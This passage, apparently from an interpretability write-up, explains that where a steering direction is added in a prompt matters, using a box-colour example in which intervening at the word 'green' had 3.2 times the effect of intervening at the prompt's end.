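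The position of the intervention also matters. One prompt said that box A was blue and box B was green, then asked for the colour of box A. Adding the direction for green at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as adding it at the end of the prompt, even though the output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the end. Someone who tried only the last position could easily have concluded that the direction was wrong.
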